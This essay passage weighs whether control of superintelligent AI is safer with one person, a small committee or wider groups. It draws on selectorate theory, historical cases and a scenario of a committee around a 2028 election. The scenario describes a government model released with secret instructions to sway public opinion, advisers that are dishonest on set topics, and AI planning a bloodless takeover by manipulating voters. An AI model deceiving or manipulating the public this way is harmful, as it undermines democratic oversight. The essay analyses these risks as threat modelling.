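Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues tested their theory on data from many countries and found that those with larger coalitions tended to have higher government spending, longer lives and less illiteracy. But most countries with large coalitions are democracies, so the researchers had to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features.

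Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the tests had failed to control for democracy. The tests included only the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict. Any variation the two shared was therefore attributed to coalition size, and the estimates for coalition size were the same as if democracy had been left out.

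When Clarke and Stone restored the real scores, 28 of the 70 published results were no longer statistically significant, and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending. The original estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without it. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more than the other features of democracy. The general idea has held up better than the original numbers, but this evidence comes from the theory's inventors.

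None of this shows much about the difference between one controller and ten. The measure of coalition size is based largely on standard democracy scores, not a head count, so it can't distinguish a ruler who needs one ally from one who needs ten. *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a critique of the theory's use for dictatorships, also questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in countries that have no working rules for replacing a leader. A controlling group beyond the reach of the law would also lack such rules. The data support a contrast between narrow and broad government, but the claim that ten controllers are slightly better than one rests on the model alone.

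### The committee and the election

Selectorate theory leaves out conscience and fear of exposure. Both matter when the committee that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine has to decide what to do about the 2028 presidential election.

By March of that year, the committee's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this would help both the public and the government. Others reply that the same argument applies to the opposition. The committee settles on the equal access described earlier, partly because a whistleblower could expose any other arrangement. The members also expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if a committee decides who wins an election.

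In September the President and his allies on the committee outnumber the members who back his opponent, but enough of his allies still vote to keep the contest mostly fair. If the AI writes speeches for one candidate, it will also write them for the other. When it advises the President on a popular policy, his opponent can get the same advice and stop him from taking all the credit.

This is the best example in the scenario of power-sharing that helps people outside the group. A single controller who wanted his party to win would have had no colleague to threaten him with exposure. But equal access mainly protected the opposition party, which had a few friends on the committee, rather than voters, who had fewer. In March most voters wanted AI development to stop. In May the government released a superhuman model with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. By September the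 Vice President, who had been trailing badly, was five points ahead. A peace treaty with China and a slower arms build-up probably helped him too. Still, the contest was fair only between two parties that both intended to continue AI development.

Voters also knew very little about the committee. When they asked who controlled the AIs, the Vice President said only that it was a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wanted to put the AIs under Congress. The Vice President said Congress would be too slow, and that answer satisfied most people.

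### Two futures for the same committee

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last. They think people would eventually work out how much power the committee had and demand it back. The committee could then plausibly either give up that power or use the AI to keep it.

In the hopeful future, some committee members plan to subvert democracy and others alert Congress or the press. Congress has real influence because the divided committee can't turn the AIs against it. Congress would be helpless if every AI in the government, the economy and the armed forces opposed it. Once the quarrel is public, wavering committee members don't want to defend the less democratic side, and control passes to Congress and perhaps later to the public. If some members of Congress want to keep control for themselves, others may be able to delay them until the next election.

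In the other future, members who have no moral objection to seizing power purge or overrule those who do, or buy them off with small concessions. Some have broken the law on their way up and fear what an honest superintelligent investigator would find if power were more widely shared. Their AI also makes a takeover easier than it has ever been. It can identify the plan least likely to fail, and it may find one that needs no violence and keeps elections in place while manipulating what voters want.

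The difference between these futures depends a good deal on the voting rules. A split among the members protects Congress if the AI does nothing until they all agree. If six of ten members can give it orders, as in the earlier example of a lockout, those six can use it against Congress too. The whistleblowers also have to act while Congress still commands people or machines that don't answer to the committee.

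A third possibility is that nobody seizes power and the public stops asking for a share of it. By 2029 in the scenario, the government pays everyone a basic income, cities are clean and diseases are disappearing. People carry an AI adviser that answers honestly except on certain topics, and its skill at public relations defuses much of the dissent. Hadshar told Qureshi about a similar outcome in which Americans would still vote, but mainly for whichever candidate offered the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and shaped what people believed. The selectorate model predicts roughly this when public goods become very cheap, with rulers giving everyone the goods that don't reduce their own power.

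### Are ten people more likely to care than one?

The best argument for a small group over a single controller is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who cares about outsiders. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a version of this argument for expanding control from the committee to Congress. It should also apply, less strongly, to expanding control from one person to ten.

How much sharing control helps outsiders depends on what the members who care about them can do. Suppose each person who might end up in control has the same independent chance of caring enough about outsiders to take a risk for them.

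| Chance that each person cares | A single controller cares | At least one of ten cares | At least six of ten care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.999% | 85% |

If one member is enough, because she can veto an abuse or warn a court that still has power, then ten people are far safer than one. If she needs a majority, sharing control helps only when most of the candidates are decent to begin with. When most of them aren't, a majority vote makes things worse, since a single controller might at least have been one of the good ones. (MacAskill's argument that a coalition's median leader is unlikely to want dictatorship has the same weakness, because it assumes that most leaders don't.)

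The members would probably not be independent either. A president who appoints half the committee is unlikely to choose people who would report him, and the members who care most may resign or lose their seats early.

Another reason to prefer ten controllers over one doesn't depend on anyone winning a vote. If each of the ten controls a tenth of the wealth that AI produces, and three would give theirs away, the public gets 30% of it. With one controller chosen at random from the same ten, the public has a 30% chance of getting everything and a 70% chance of getting nothing. The average is the same, but a person without food or medicine gains much more from the first share of wealth than from the last, so the certain 30% is better for almost everyone.

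The same division makes cruelty on a smaller scale more likely. If one powerful person in twenty is cruel, a single controller has a 5% chance of being cruel and would have power over everyone. Among ten members, there is a 40% chance that at least one is cruel, and he would have power over the people in his tenth. If the members had agreed not to interfere with one another, they would have agreed to let him mistreat those people. Outsiders would be better served by an agreement that lets members share the wealth without owning people, and lets any member object to how another treats outsiders.

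### Could a single ruler be better?

There is also a serious case for a single controller. Rulers have always had to worry about being overthrown, and many have killed people because of it. A person with sole control of a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear. He would not need to exploit anyone's labour, and making the whole population rich would cost him almost nothing. He could ask a very capable adviser for the truth whenever he liked. Most people wish others slightly more good than ill, so he might become kinder over decades of safety and reflection. If he had rivals with similar machines, he would have to become more ruthless to avoid losing to them.

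Some history supports this. For about two centuries, Ottoman sultans commonly had their brothers killed, because any of them could lead a revolt. Mehmed III had 19 brothers strangled when he took the throne in 1595. The killings became much less common after the dynasty began to confine princes and pass the throne to the eldest. Rulers have also caused deaths they did not want because they had bad information. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple meat deliveries in a year, and did so partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined the region's farms. Nobody told Khrushchev in time, but an honest AI would have.

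Psychology experiments also give some support. In experiments that Jon Maner and Nicole Mead published in 2010, most leaders worked for their group. But leaders who liked to dominate others withheld information and sidelined their most able colleagues when they could lose their position, and not when it was secure.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense, and honest people did this too. Insecurity can't explain this, since the followers could not remove the leaders. But neither set of experiments resembles decades of absolute power, and the way students divide small sums may tell us little about how presidents behave.

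History also gives less support to the claim about honest advice. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside. Mao took this accurate warning as a challenge to his authority. He dismissed Peng, attacked others who agreed with him and continued the policy. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser could likewise tell it to stop raising a subject, and he might never notice the harm this caused.

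The reign of King Leopold II of Belgium is close to a controlled comparison of shared and sole power. In Belgium he shared power with a parliament and ruled tolerably well. From 1885 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he had no rival. His agents there used forced labour, hostage-taking and mutilation to collect rubber, and a very large number of people died. International campaigners forced him to hand the colony to the Belgian state in 1908.

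People whom a ruler doesn't need have often fared badly too. This weakens a defender's reply that Leopold needed workers to get rubber, whereas a ruler with robots would not. Settlers in North America mostly wanted the land of the people living there, not their labour, and drove them off. A future ruler would presumably have plenty of land, but he might still have a religion to impose or an idea of how people ought to live, and his subjects would have no way to refuse.

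The argument also leaves out the struggle for sole control that he must win before he can be secure. If rivalry corrupts people, the winner will be among the most corrupted. We would then be relying on a recovery that nobody has ever observed, and nobody could remove him if it didn't happen.

Even if secure power does improve people, it doesn't follow that there should be only one ruler, because several rulers could be secure too. If a trustworthy AI protected the positions of ten members, they would have as little to fear from one another as a single ruler has from his subjects. They could reflect for just as long, and if one of them turned out to be cruel, the other nine could check him. The case for one controller is strongest where such an arrangement is impossible and the alternative is ten rivals, each about to attack the others.

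### Should everyone have it?

Hadshar argues for spreading access to AI because AI could end the dependence on human workers. She told Qureshi that ordinary people can now always withhold their labor, because nobody can confiscate their ability to work. If AI can do all the work, anyone with enough chips can create more workers by copying AI systems, and people without comparable systems would have little to offer or threaten with.

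Widely distributed power has a better historical record than one-man rule. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed around three million people. India has had severe food shortages since independence in 1947 but no famine on that scale. The economist Amartya Sen argues that elections and a free press make it politically dangerous for a government to ignore hunger. Mao's government faced neither and could ignore hunger, though China was about as poor as India.

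Votes and newspapers can't kill millions of people, but a sufficiently advanced AI might help its user do so. If a billion people had unrestricted access to a system that could design a plague, and one in ten million wanted to use it that way, there would be a hundred attempts. Defenders would have more AI than the attackers and might use it to cure a new virus or shoot down a drone, but they would have to succeed against every kind of attack. If there were ten kinds, and a 95% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance that all ten defences would hold is only about 60%.

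These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real balance between attack and defence. Nuclear weapons are still out of individuals' reach after eighty years, so the most destructive technologies may stay that way. But it would be reckless to count on that for technologies nobody has invented yet. The obvious precaution is constant surveillance of what everyone does with their AI, but that would give enormous power to whoever did the watching.

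However, AI can be widely distributed without letting everybody do everything with it. A company that sells access to a model already lets millions of people use it while refusing some requests. These users get most of the benefit but can't remove the restrictions, which they could do if they had the weights. This reduces the danger from individuals, but the company still controls what is refused, and it could refuse requests from its critics.

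Hadshar's own proposals would spread control beyond a small group, but not to everyone. She wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have frontier systems, and she wants computing power to be spread more widely. She is sceptical of a single national project. She would rather an international body hire several competing developers, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did with its contractors, than build everything itself.

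Giving outsiders such as newspapers and courts access to good AI systems seems better for everyone outside the controlling group than any choice between one controller and ten. A few thousand people with these systems and different employers could investigate the controlling group, and most wouldn't need the capabilities that make universal access dangerous. In the hopeful future for the fictional committee, they could understand the whistleblower's warning and act on it, as someone outside must. But somebody has to choose which newspapers and courts get access, and if the controlling group does, it can leave out the ones most likely to cause it trouble.
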